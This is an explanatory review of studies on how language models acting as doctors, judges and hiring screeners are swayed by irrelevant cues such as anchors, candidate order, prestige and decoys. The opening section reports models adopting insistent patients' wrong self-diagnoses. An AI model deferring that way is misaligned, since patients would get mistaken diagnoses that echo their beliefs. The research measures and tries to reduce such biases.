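Six older models from OpenAI and Google, acting as doctors, were all less accurate with insistent patients than with neutral patients, who described the case fully. Insistent patients believed in a plausible wrong answer from the start. They stressed the details that supported it and played down the rest without leaving any out. The drop in accuracy ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell from 64% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

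The errors often matched what the patient believed, from 47% of errors for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with one-third, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over three wrong answers. That baseline is too low because the patient's belief was the wrong answer that had scored as most plausible, so it would probably account for more than a third of errors anyway.

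The conclusion that GPT-3.5 Turbo defers to insistent patients holds even when the baseline is its total error rate with neutral patients. It gave the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of all consultations with insistent patients, but made errors of any kind in only 36% of those with neutral patients. The corresponding rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro were about 16% and 27%, so its pattern of errors is weak evidence of deference, although its accuracy did fall when patients insisted.

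Part of the loss may also come from insistent patients giving a slanted account of their symptoms, which would make diagnosis harder for a human doctor too. But the facts that pointed to the right answer were still available, so a model that adopted the patient's diagnosis gave it too much weight. The experiment tests an extreme form of self-diagnosis, and Zuo and colleagues say it may overestimate the errors in ordinary consultations, where patients are less certain and can change their minds.

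### A separate model for the diagnosis

Simple remedies had little effect. Lowering the temperature did not help and made some weaker models worse, perhaps because the patient's account had already made the wrong answer the most probable. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with insistent patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling it to watch for bias, or to separate objective facts from opinions, helped some models and harmed others.

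Using a second model for the diagnosis worked better. The original model still interviewed the patient, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, read the transcript and chose the answer. This raised accuracy with insistent patients by 10 to 39 points for five of the six interviewing models and lowered it by one point for the sixth, GPT-4o.

| Interviewing model | Accuracy when it also diagnoses, neutral → insistent patient | Loss (points) | Accuracy when o1-mini diagnoses, neutral → insistent patient | Loss (points) |
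|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% → 73.8% | 8.5 | 85.2% → 72.8% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% → 65.8% | 7.0 | 81.0% → 75.5% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% → 47.5% | 22.0 | 77.8% → 67.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% → 48.5% | 19.5 | 78.5% → 67.3% | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% → 25.0% | 39.0 | 78.5% → 63.7% | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% → 35.5% | 25.8 | 78.3% → 65.8% | 12.5 |

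Zuo and colleagues say the gains recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the patient's bias, except with GPT-4o. But some of the gain came from the second model being better at the exam, which also raised accuracy with neutral patients by 3 to 17 points. The gap in accuracy between neutral and insistent patients is a better measure of resistance to the patient's belief. It shrank for five interviewing models but remained between 5.5 and 14.8 points, and it grew for GPT-4o.

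The remaining gap probably comes from the transcript, because a second model reconsidering the diagnosis cannot ask the questions that the interviewing model missed. When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless favour two models, because reasoning models cost more and may converse less fluently, though they did not measure fluency. For a patient with a firm but mistaken belief, their results support using the stronger model throughout.

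### Newer models and striking details

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar tested newer models more broadly, using striking details instead of opinions. They asked the models for the single most probable diagnosis in short cases with and without one such detail. For example, a 22-year-old with fever, cough and aching muscles most probably has a common respiratory infection, but adding that he returned from Nigeria a week ago brings malaria to mind.

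Adding the detail to 21 cases raised the rate at which 47 doctors and medical students chose the less probable diagnosis from 2% to 28%. On the same cases, the combined rate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.1% to 59%. The detail misled the models much more often than the human participants, even though the models did better without it.

The consequences depend on what the patient does with the answer. Unlike a friend's guess, a trip to Nigeria is real evidence of malaria, and a feverish traveller needs a malaria test even if a respiratory infection is more likely. The error would do harm if it led the patient or doctor to stop looking for the more common illness or start the wrong treatment.

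Across all 100 cases, the three models chose the less probable diagnosis 51% of the time when the vivid detail was present. Telling them to consider how common each illness is, and not to let vivid details decide unless they materially changed the probabilities, cut this to 26%. Telling them to avoid missing rare or serious illnesses raised it to 74%. A developer who adds such an instruction to prevent missed emergencies could therefore make models more responsive to a single alarming detail. All the models answered with their reasoning modes off, so the size of the effect may differ in products that leave them on.

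## Numerical anchors and sympathy in legal judgments

Random numbers, such as the result of a dice throw, change the sentences that lawyers choose for crimes such as theft. In the most similar test of a language model so far, an irrelevant number had a much smaller effect. The evidence on sympathy is mixed. A model deciding an appeal followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but models that rated people's character or set damages responded to details with little legal relevance.

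Some courts and arbitrators already use such systems. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner, mentions surveys in which a majority of US federal judges report using AI tools in some capacity. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for resolving disputes.

### Lawyers and loaded dice

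The human evidence comes mainly from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), in which the researchers asked legal professionals to sentence a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the case and then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the number was random. Participants judged whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a total of three or nine.

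*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the junior lawyers' average sentence was 5.28 months after a demand for three months and 7.81 months after a demand for nine. The difference of 2.53 months is 42% of the six-month gap between the two demands. Yet 79% of the participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision. Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but more certain of their sentences.

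A possible explanation comes from a further experiment, in which participants who had seen a high number found it easier to think of incriminating arguments. The number may have changed how they saw the case as well as the sentence they chose.

### The dice test of a decision model

Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. A decision model reads a written case and a question, then returns a choice or a score instead of free text. It also gives a probability for each permitted answer, and other software can act on this output directly. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.

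Each prompt gave the total of two dice and then described the same shoplifting case. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers used these to calculate an average sentence. They collected 500 answers for each total from 2 to 12.

The average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice totaled 3 and 6.55 months when they totaled 9. The difference of 0.30 months, or about nine days (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.32 months), is 5% of the gap between the two totals. The average sentence rose by 0.47 months between totals of 2 and 12, although it fell slightly at first. The dice have nothing to do with the theft, so even this small shift is an error.

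Comparing Jev's result with the lawyers' 42% probably makes Jev look more resistant to anchoring than it is. In the lawyers' test, the dice set the prosecutor's demand in months, while Jev's dice had no stated connection to the sentence. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) distinguishes tests that ask for a comparison with the anchor before the estimate, as the lawyers' test did, from tests that only mention a number, as Jev's did.

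Jev's answer scale also restricted the effect. The lawyers' sentences ranged from one to twelve months, but Jev could not go below three or above nine. Its confidence never exceeded 17.6%, which means it spread its probabilities widely over the scale. This kept the average close to the six-month midpoint. A fairer comparison would give Jev a random demand from a prosecutor and a wider range of sentences.

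### Stable choices and unstable probabilities

Jev did well on several other tests. It correctly answered all nine cognitive reflection questions, which have an obvious but wrong answer, 500 times each. For example, a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now second, not first. Jev also refused to continue a failing project in all 2,000 answers, whether or not the prompt mentioned money already spent on it. In a test of car prices with 125 buyers' names, the only statistically clear gap between ethnic groups was $12.30, on prices of about $29,500.

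Jev made a probability error on new questions that it avoided on a well-known one. One task asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination cannot be more probable than the job alone. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times and an adapted version incorrectly all 500 times. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. In a legal case, the same error would make a detailed accusation seem more probable than one part of it.

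The framing test shows why choices alone can understate a bias. In the well-known version, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of answers when the prompt described gains and 97% when it described losses, while in the original human study the share fell from 72% to 22%. But the probability Jev gave to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points under the loss wording. In an adapted version, that probability fell by 11 points, although Jev's choice never changed.

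Such shifts matter when software acts on the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80%. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer stayed the same. The order of the options sometimes changed which one Jev chose. When Jev compared two safety programmes, it favoured the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of answers, but this fell to 65.6% when that programme was listed first.

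Imperatrice and colleagues used only one or two scenarios for most biases, so Jev might respond differently to another theft or another charge.

### Evidence order and a model's own earlier rating

When a model reviews a case in stages, a number it produces early on may influence its later judgment. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read incriminating and exonerating evidence in either order and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In half the conditions, the models also gave a rating after the first part of the evidence. The researchers compared the results with those of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

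People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. This recency effect is hard to defend, because the evidence was the same in each order and should lead to the same probability of guilt.

When the exonerating evidence came first, both models gave higher final guilt ratings if they had also rated guilt halfway through. If the intermediate rating had worked as a simple anchor, it should have held the final rating down. A court that asks a model for a preliminary assessment could therefore change the final one, even without new evidence.

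Telling the models to reason more carefully did not reliably reduce the order effect. One such prompt reduced GPT-4o's effect by 0.32 points on the ten-point scale. Another, which also told the model to be ready to justify its rating, increased GPT-5.2's effect by 0.39 points.

### Sympathetic victims and prestigious defendants

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models from 2025 for halo effects and for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. In one vignette, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, and in a second version the classmate breaks it. All five models rated the student as more moral in the second version, although the damage is not evidence about her character.

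The other vignettes varied prestige. The models set compensation for employees who sued either an ordinary or a prestigious company. They sentenced either a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients, and they rated the likelihood of a death sentence after testimony from an expert at either Yale or Ohio State. The study ran each version ten times per model and compared the averages with figures from earlier research on people.

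| Comparison | Difference in people | Difference in models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating of victim and non-victim (9-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Award against prestigious and ordinary company | 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| Sentence for doctor and receptionist | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| Likelihood of death sentence with Ohio State and Yale expert (10-point scale) | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

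In every model, the virtuous victim effect was at least as large as in people. The study did not test whether a higher moral rating of the victim led to a harsher sentence for the offender, but such a rating could affect the verdict when a case depends on whether the court believes the victim.

People also show less support for victims of sexual assault who had first consented to intimacy. The study reports no such penalty in the models. This is weak evidence, because only two models answered both the versions with and without earlier consent. Both models averaged 9 out of 9 on each version, and scores at the top of the scale can hide a difference.

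The results on prestige are less clear. Some of the differences may be defensible. A prestigious company may be richer, and some courts consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages. A doctor who steals from patients may have abused greater trust. Other differences may be noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the companies ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ten runs cannot give a reliable average with that much variation. The human figures came from different cases, so the table supports only a rough comparison with the models.

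### Precedent and sympathy in "Judge AI"

When a case has a clear legal answer, sympathy seems to matter less to a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for people. The case has four versions, in which the defendant appears either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o's decisions with those of 31 US federal judges and a group of students.

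Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and the students, while sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. The Tech.co news article *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT followed the law in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%.

Both results are less certain than the contrast between them suggests. The 31 judges were split across four versions, so each version had only about eight. GPT-4o's high rate of following precedent also left little room to detect an effect of sympathy.

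Posner and Saran's summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), describes how they tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another prompt, told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

In a later experiment, judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School. When a model follows precedent, its decisions still depend on which cases the prompt contains. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the outcomes and the facts of earlier cases shifted a model's decisions in opposite directions.

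Personal details affected models' judgments when they acted as jurors. Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, collected 2,304 answers about a sexual assault case from GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like human mock jurors, the models rated guilt as more likely when the defendant was white or faced five allegations instead of one. Their ratings also rose when the accuser had reported the assault sooner, though the timing of the report made little difference to people. The models gave a higher average probability of guilt than people did (64% against 59%) but returned fewer guilty verdicts (21% against 49%). They may have required stronger proof to convict, in which case a bias in their probabilities would not always change the verdict.

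### Impartiality or unused discretion

A model should ignore sympathy only when the law makes it irrelevant. The war crimes appeal tested whether a decision would follow precedent, so GPT-4o looks impartial for ignoring sympathy there. In sentencing, however, many legal systems let judges consider remorse, age or family circumstances, and a model that treated these facts as irrelevant would misapply the law. A judge who used it for advice might overlook a reason for leniency and give too harsh a sentence.

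Posner and Saran note that GPT-4o decided much like students who were not qualified to be judges. In the 2026 lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges depart from strict rules because they have learned when a rule would produce an unjust result. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but may omit the actual ones.

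The argument depends on experience improving judgment. Englich's results give reason to doubt this, because experience made judges more certain but not less biased. Judges who respond to a sympathetic defendant may be using legitimate discretion, or they may prefer some people to others. The later experiment on choice of law leaves a similar ambiguity, because it counts every departure from the law as an error, even when a flexible standard allows discretion.

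A better test would vary legally relevant and irrelevant facts in the same case. A good judge would give weight to a defendant's remorse, where the law permits this, but not to a charming life story. "Judge AI" cannot show whether a model can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. GPT-4o gave sympathy no weight even when told to, which suggests that it might not be able to.

Consistent sentencing does not show that a model is unbiased. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper presents this as a sign of greater accuracy. But if all the judges responded to the same irrelevant detail, their average would be biased too, and a model that matched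 it would still be rated as accurate.

### Prosecutors' demands, damages claims and settlement advice

The most practical legal anchors are the numbers that the parties put forward. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that human judges gave sentences almost eight months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12 months, although a computer science student had made the demand in both cases. Prosecutors' demands also influence defence lawyers' recommendations, so a model that advises the defence could fail its client if those demands influence it too.

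No published experiment seems to have varied a prosecutor's demand and measured the effect on the sentence a model gives. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instead studies models' tendency to favour prosecution when they write memos for prosecutors. If a prosecutor bases a demand on such a memo, the demand could anchor a human judge's sentence and carry the model's bias into it.

There is a similar gap for damages claims. Human juries award more when plaintiffs ask for more, and legal limits on damages can raise awards by acting as anchors. An analysis quoted by Palo Alto University found that anchoring was somewhat weaker in criminal than in civil cases, and that a low counter-offer removed little of the effect. If a model is used to estimate the value of a claim, the file it is given would usually include the plaintiff's figure.

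*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It had models play the judge, plaintiff and defendant in Chinese civil cases. In the tests of what influences a judgment, Kimi-K2.5 both played the judge and scored how well each judgment matched the real one. Strengthening the plaintiff's role raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while changing the order of the evidence lowered it to 5.09. These scores don't show whether the award rose with the claim. A direct test would change the sum demanded while keeping the injury and evidence the same. It would also need a version with a visibly random sum, because a real claim may contain information about the loss.

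Evidence on framing in legal advice is also thin. Zhang and colleagues' framing test included some legal scenarios but asked only for brief answers. The choice between a settlement and a trial is an important case for clients. A lawyer can describe the same offer as a certain payment or as giving up part of a claim, and a model swayed by the wording could lead a client to accept too little or risk an expensive defeat.

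## Presentation order in the comparison of job candidates

An employer can have a model rate each candidate separately or compare several in one prompt. A comparison prompt has to list the candidates in some order, and in most tests that order affected which one the model chose. Some models favoured the first candidate and others the last, so an employer cannot tell which position has the advantage without testing the model it uses.

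### Separate ratings and comparisons

When a model rates each resume in a separate prompt, the order of candidates cannot affect the ratings. Employers may still prefer to have the model compare candidates, since several applicants can get the same rating. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) cites a growing body of research that recommends comparisons as more consistent and closer to how people judge.

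Even when a model rates candidates separately, the order of the facts about each one can affect the rating. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models rated candidates described by the same adjectives in different orders. When the ratings differed, they were higher for candidates whose negative traits came first and positive ones last.

### The swap test

The swap test presents the same two candidates in both orders. Let p1 be the probability that the model chooses the stronger candidate when that candidate comes first, and p2 the probability when that candidate comes second. The order effect is p2 − p1, which is positive if the model favors the second candidate (recency) and negative if it favors the first (primacy). Accuracy averaged over both orders is (p1 + p2)/2.

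Suppose a model compares two nurses 100 times in each order and must choose one each time. It picks the stronger nurse 40 times when she is listed first and 90 times when she is listed second. The order effect is 50 percentage points, and the balanced accuracy, which averages the two orders, is 65%. The model favors the stronger nurse overall, but it favors the weaker one when the stronger one is listed first. If the hospital's software lists the oldest applications first, the stronger nurse could lose the job because she applied earlier.

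Balanced accuracy alone can hide this, because a model that scored 65% in both orders would have the same average. Only high accuracy rules out a large order effect. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made pairs of resumes by removing required qualifications from a base version or adding preferred ones. With the order randomised, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. Its p1 and p2 therefore average about 96%, and since neither can exceed 100%, they can differ by at most about eight points.

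### A preference for later candidates

The order effect could be much larger in other models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method to test four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a resume with only the required qualifications, seven variants that each lacked one to three of these, and seven that each added one to three preferred qualifications, for a total of 210 resumes.

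All four models chose the stronger resume more often when it came second. The paper gives the difference as 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Both models chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Under either interpretation, balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two orders, was therefore at most 71% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and below 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

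Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker resume was more likely to win than the stronger one when it came second. The models could also declare a tie, so this follows only if ties were rare. If a model chose the stronger resume in 40% of comparisons and declared a tie in 25%, the weaker one would win only 35%.

Human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgments, so a model that preferred the "weaker" resume was not always wrong. But disagreement about quality cannot explain why the choice changed with the order of the resumes.

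The models also compared four candidates in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was the most likely choice, but its chances were best when listed last and fell as it moved up the list.

Scoring each candidate separately avoided this problem and still detected most differences in qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed one required qualification, the average score out of 100 fell in 79% to 100% of the jobs, depending on the model. These were averages of 20 answers, and a single score would be less reliable.

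### A preference for the first candidate

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found the opposite preference, for the first candidate, in 21 of 22 models. The other model favoured the second candidate. Each model chose between two closely matched CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 700 job descriptions in 70 professions, then chose again with the names swapped. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, an order effect of about −27 points.

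Presentation order affected the models' choices more than gender did in this experiment. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but the gender gap nearly disappeared when they rated each CV separately.

A preregistered audit of newer models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found a much smaller advantage for the first candidate. The audit covered 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, sent to five models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The names in the requests signalled race and gender. In rankings of four job applications of differing quality, coming first improved an application's rank by an average of 0.11 places (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine lists. This figure pools the five models, so stronger preferences in opposite directions could partly cancel out.

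None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, compared with 0.094 for being listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that the results of such audits reflect how the audits are constructed more than demographic bias, but the difference between the two effects was too uncertain to show which was larger. For loans and triage, demographic effects larger than the order effect could also have gone undetected in the rankings.

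The instructions allowed ties, and the models always ranked applications equal when they were identical except for the name or a hobby. They may not recognise two equally good applicants in practice, however. When Castleman and colleagues reworded resumes without changing the qualifications, models did not reliably decline to choose between the versions.

### Why the direction varies

The four studies differ in several ways that could affect which place a model favours.

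| Study | Candidates compared | Ties allowed | Place favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Pairs and threes of similar quality | No | First among strong candidates, later among weak ones |
| Rozado | Closely matched pairs | No | First in 21 of 22 models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Fours of differing quality | Yes | First, by a small margin |
| Roy and colleagues | Pairs and fours with known differences in qualifications | Yes, in pairs | Second in pairs, last in fours |

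Candidate quality may be one reason why studies differ on which position models favour. Yin and colleagues gave three older models resumes at four levels of quality. When comparing two resumes, the models favoured the first at higher levels and the second at lower ones, but each model switched at a different level. When comparing three, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku often favoured the middle one if quality was low. Rozado's CVs may have been strong enough to produce a preference for the first. Quality does not easily explain Roy and colleagues' results, though, because their models favoured the last of four resumes both when the researchers removed required qualifications and when they added preferred ones.

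A preference for certain labels can also look like an order effect. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested lists of 15 resumes labelled A to O. Shuffling the labels showed that much of one model's apparent preference for first place was a preference for the letter A. A label preference cannot explain Rozado's main result, because the candidates in that test had names. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time, a much smaller effect than being listed first.

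The age of the models does not clearly explain the contrast either. Rozado first released the study in May 2025, before the models that Roy and colleagues tested came out, but Vohra and Ravikiran also used newer models and found a preference for the first candidate. Rozado tested none of the models that Roy and colleagues used, so differences between models could account for the whole contrast. Testing the same models on both sets of resumes would show how much of the contrast comes from the resumes.

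### Ties and distorted preferences

An order effect does little harm if it only breaks ties, since either candidate would do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models use order to break ties. A model with no preference may always pick the first option, and averaging over both orders turns this into an even split. This averaging made predictions of the models' other choices more accurate. The paper also found that order effects were rarer in larger models, which more often had a clear preference.

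Yin and colleagues showed that order can also override a real preference. In their simplified example, a model assigns one candidate a value of 5.1 and another a value of 5, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the first candidate, because the better one leads 5.3 to 5 when listed first and the weaker one leads 5.2 to 5.1 when listed first. Across both orders, the better candidate therefore wins half the time, as it would if the model had no preference.

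A higher temperature can reveal the difference between the candidates. If the temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value, the model chooses the better candidate 87.5% of the time when that candidate is first and 37.5% when second. Balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%, although the order effect is still −50 points. In tests with paint colours, a significant preference appeared at temperature 1 in eight of 12 pairs that had seemed tied at temperature zero. Yin and colleagues report similar results for resumes, including one that the model chose 1.5 times as often as the other in its pair.

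Indifference is also unlikely to explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices in the study by Roy and colleagues. When they asked it about each qualification separately, it detected 87% of the missing required ones, yet it chose the stronger resume less than half the time when that resume came first. MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%, so some of its order effect may come from failing to notice that one resume was weaker.

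### The decoy effect

A comparison also depends on who else is on the list, since an inferior candidate can act as a decoy that makes a similar but better one more attractive. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this with candidates for six jobs. In one case, three nurses had the following experience, and the prompt said that both skills were equally important:

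| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy is worse than the target in both skills, but better than the competitor in patient care. Nobody should hire the decoy, and its presence gives no information about the other two candidates, so adding it should not make the target more likely to be chosen.

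The researchers measured how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the target with and without the decoy, averaging over the possible orders. The decoy made the models more likely to choose the target in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias.

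A recruitment database can create a decoy by accident if it keeps an applicant's old CV next to the current one, because the weaker old version could help the applicant win. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could also create this advantage by submitting a fake, weaker CV along with their real one.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and the newer evidence comes from tasks other than hiring. The decoy effect persisted in the reasoning models that answered the medical cases described earlier. In a test by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose pale coral over emerald green for a child's room, whichever was listed first. When the list was emerald green, pale coral and beige, it consistently chose emerald green. This shows that an unchosen option can reverse a choice, although the test was not a standard decoy test because beige was not clearly a worse version of emerald green.

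### What balancing the order fixes

Balancing the order puts each candidate in each position equally often, so no one gains an overall advantage from their place on the list. This takes two prompts for two candidates. Four candidates can be listed in 24 orders, but four prompts are enough to put each candidate in each position once.

Randomising the order takes less computation but achieves less. It stops an employer from favouring the same people every time, as an alphabetical list might, but the result for each applicant still depends on luck. In the example of the two nurses, a single comparison in random order would reject the stronger one 35% of the time.

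Running both orders also shows which decisions are unreliable. If the two answers in the nurse example are independent, the model picks the stronger nurse in both orders 36% of the time and the weaker one in both orders 6% of the time, so when its answers agree, they are right about 86% of the time. The answers disagree in the other 58% of cases, which the employer could send to a person. A decision agent would need another rule for those cases, such as scoring each candidate separately and comparing the scores.

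Balancing the presentation order does not fully reveal the preferences that the order effect hides. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by other models, gives the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and, in the remaining 20%, picks the machine-written text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, it chooses the machine-written text 58% of the time, although its preference without the order effect could be as high as 90%. In hiring, a strong preference for the better candidate could similarly look like near indifference.

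Balancing the order of presentation does not remove biases that are independent of a candidate's position. Valkanova and Yordanov still found the decoy effect after averaging over the orders, and the models Rozado tested still favoured women when each name appeared on both CVs. The wording of a CV or an earlier rating in the file can also help the same candidate in every order.

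## Halo effects, resume style and earlier scores in the rating of candidates

Rating each candidate in a separate prompt removes the effect of presentation order, but other irrelevant details can still change the score. A famous employer may raise a candidate's scores for unrelated skills, a reworded resume may score differently from the original, and an earlier rating in the file may influence the new one. Researchers have tested resume style on job applications but have done little to test halo effects or earlier ratings there, so most of the evidence on those two comes from other material.

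Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. But a finer scale can also show small effects of irrelevant factors that a pass-or-fail decision would hide.

### Halo or reasonable inference

Suppose a candidate for a finance job has worked at a famous bank. If the bank hires only good financial modellers, its name on the resume is evidence of modelling skill, and a higher mark for modelling is reasonable. A higher mark for Spanish because of the bank's name would be a halo effect, since the name isn't evidence of how well the candidate speaks Spanish.

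An experiment could separate a halo effect from a reasonable inference by changing only the employer's name on a resume and asking for a mark for each skill. Some versions would also include direct evidence of skill, such as a test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of applicants from a famous bank are good modellers, compared with 40% from a lesser-known one, and that good modellers pass a practical test 95% of the time and others 5% of the time. Among applicants who pass, about 97% from the famous bank and 93% from the other are good modellers, so the gap should shrink from 20 percentage points to about four. If a model still gave the famous bank's applicant a much higher mark, it would be giving the name too much weight. The employer's name should not affect the mark for Spanish, with or without a test.

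No published study seems to have run this experiment on job candidates. In the closest general test, Malberg and colleagues asked 20 models from 2024 to rate one attribute of an asset on a seven-point scale. A second version of the prompt also described an unrelated attribute as good or bad. The average halo score was 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a rise in rating from 4 to 6 would count as 0.33. Every model had a positive score, from 0.14 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The result depends on the two attributes being unrelated, and it may not apply to candidates or newer models.

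Essay marking allows a comparison between models and people. Good writers often do well on both organisation and style, so a correlation between those marks does not by itself show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for real differences between essays. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The models were thus mostly less prone to halo effects than the people. The absolute values mean little, since those for the same human raters fell to between 0 and 0.26 when the researchers analysed them without the models.

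### Prestigious universities

Tests of prestige in hiring usually vary the candidate's university and record an overall score or decision. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tested four models with the same credentials from different universities, in scenarios about hiring, scholarships, loans, health research and public policy. Replacing the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador with MIT raised the average score by 0.30 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). A further experiment varied prestige and country separately. In its hiring scenarios, a prestigious university added 0.16 points, and a university in the United States rather than Latin America added 0.19. Differences this small would change the outcome only for candidates close to a cut-off.

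Publishing in *Nature* instead of a little-known journal added 1.94 points, compared with 0.34 for the university in the same experiment. The inference from the journal is easier to defend, because a paper in a highly selective journal is evidence about the candidate's own work.

*When Names Change Verdicts* measured decisions instead of scores. Across 11 models, changing a credential reversed 10.9% of hiring decisions, while changing a name reversed 2.7%. Trivial edits, such as changing punctuation, reversed about 5% of decisions across all fields, so only the credential result is distinguishable from noise. That result is based on about 110 pairs and has a confidence interval of 6.4% to 18.1%.

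The same study had models extract facts such as experience and skills, which a fixed formula then turned into a decision. With this method, none of the changes to names, credentials or wording reversed a hiring decision. However, the formula cannot make allowances for an unusual career, and it works only if the model extracts the facts consistently. Across all ten fields, GPT-5.2's rate of reversed decisions rose from 3.7% to 6.2% with this method, which the paper attributes to inconsistent extraction.

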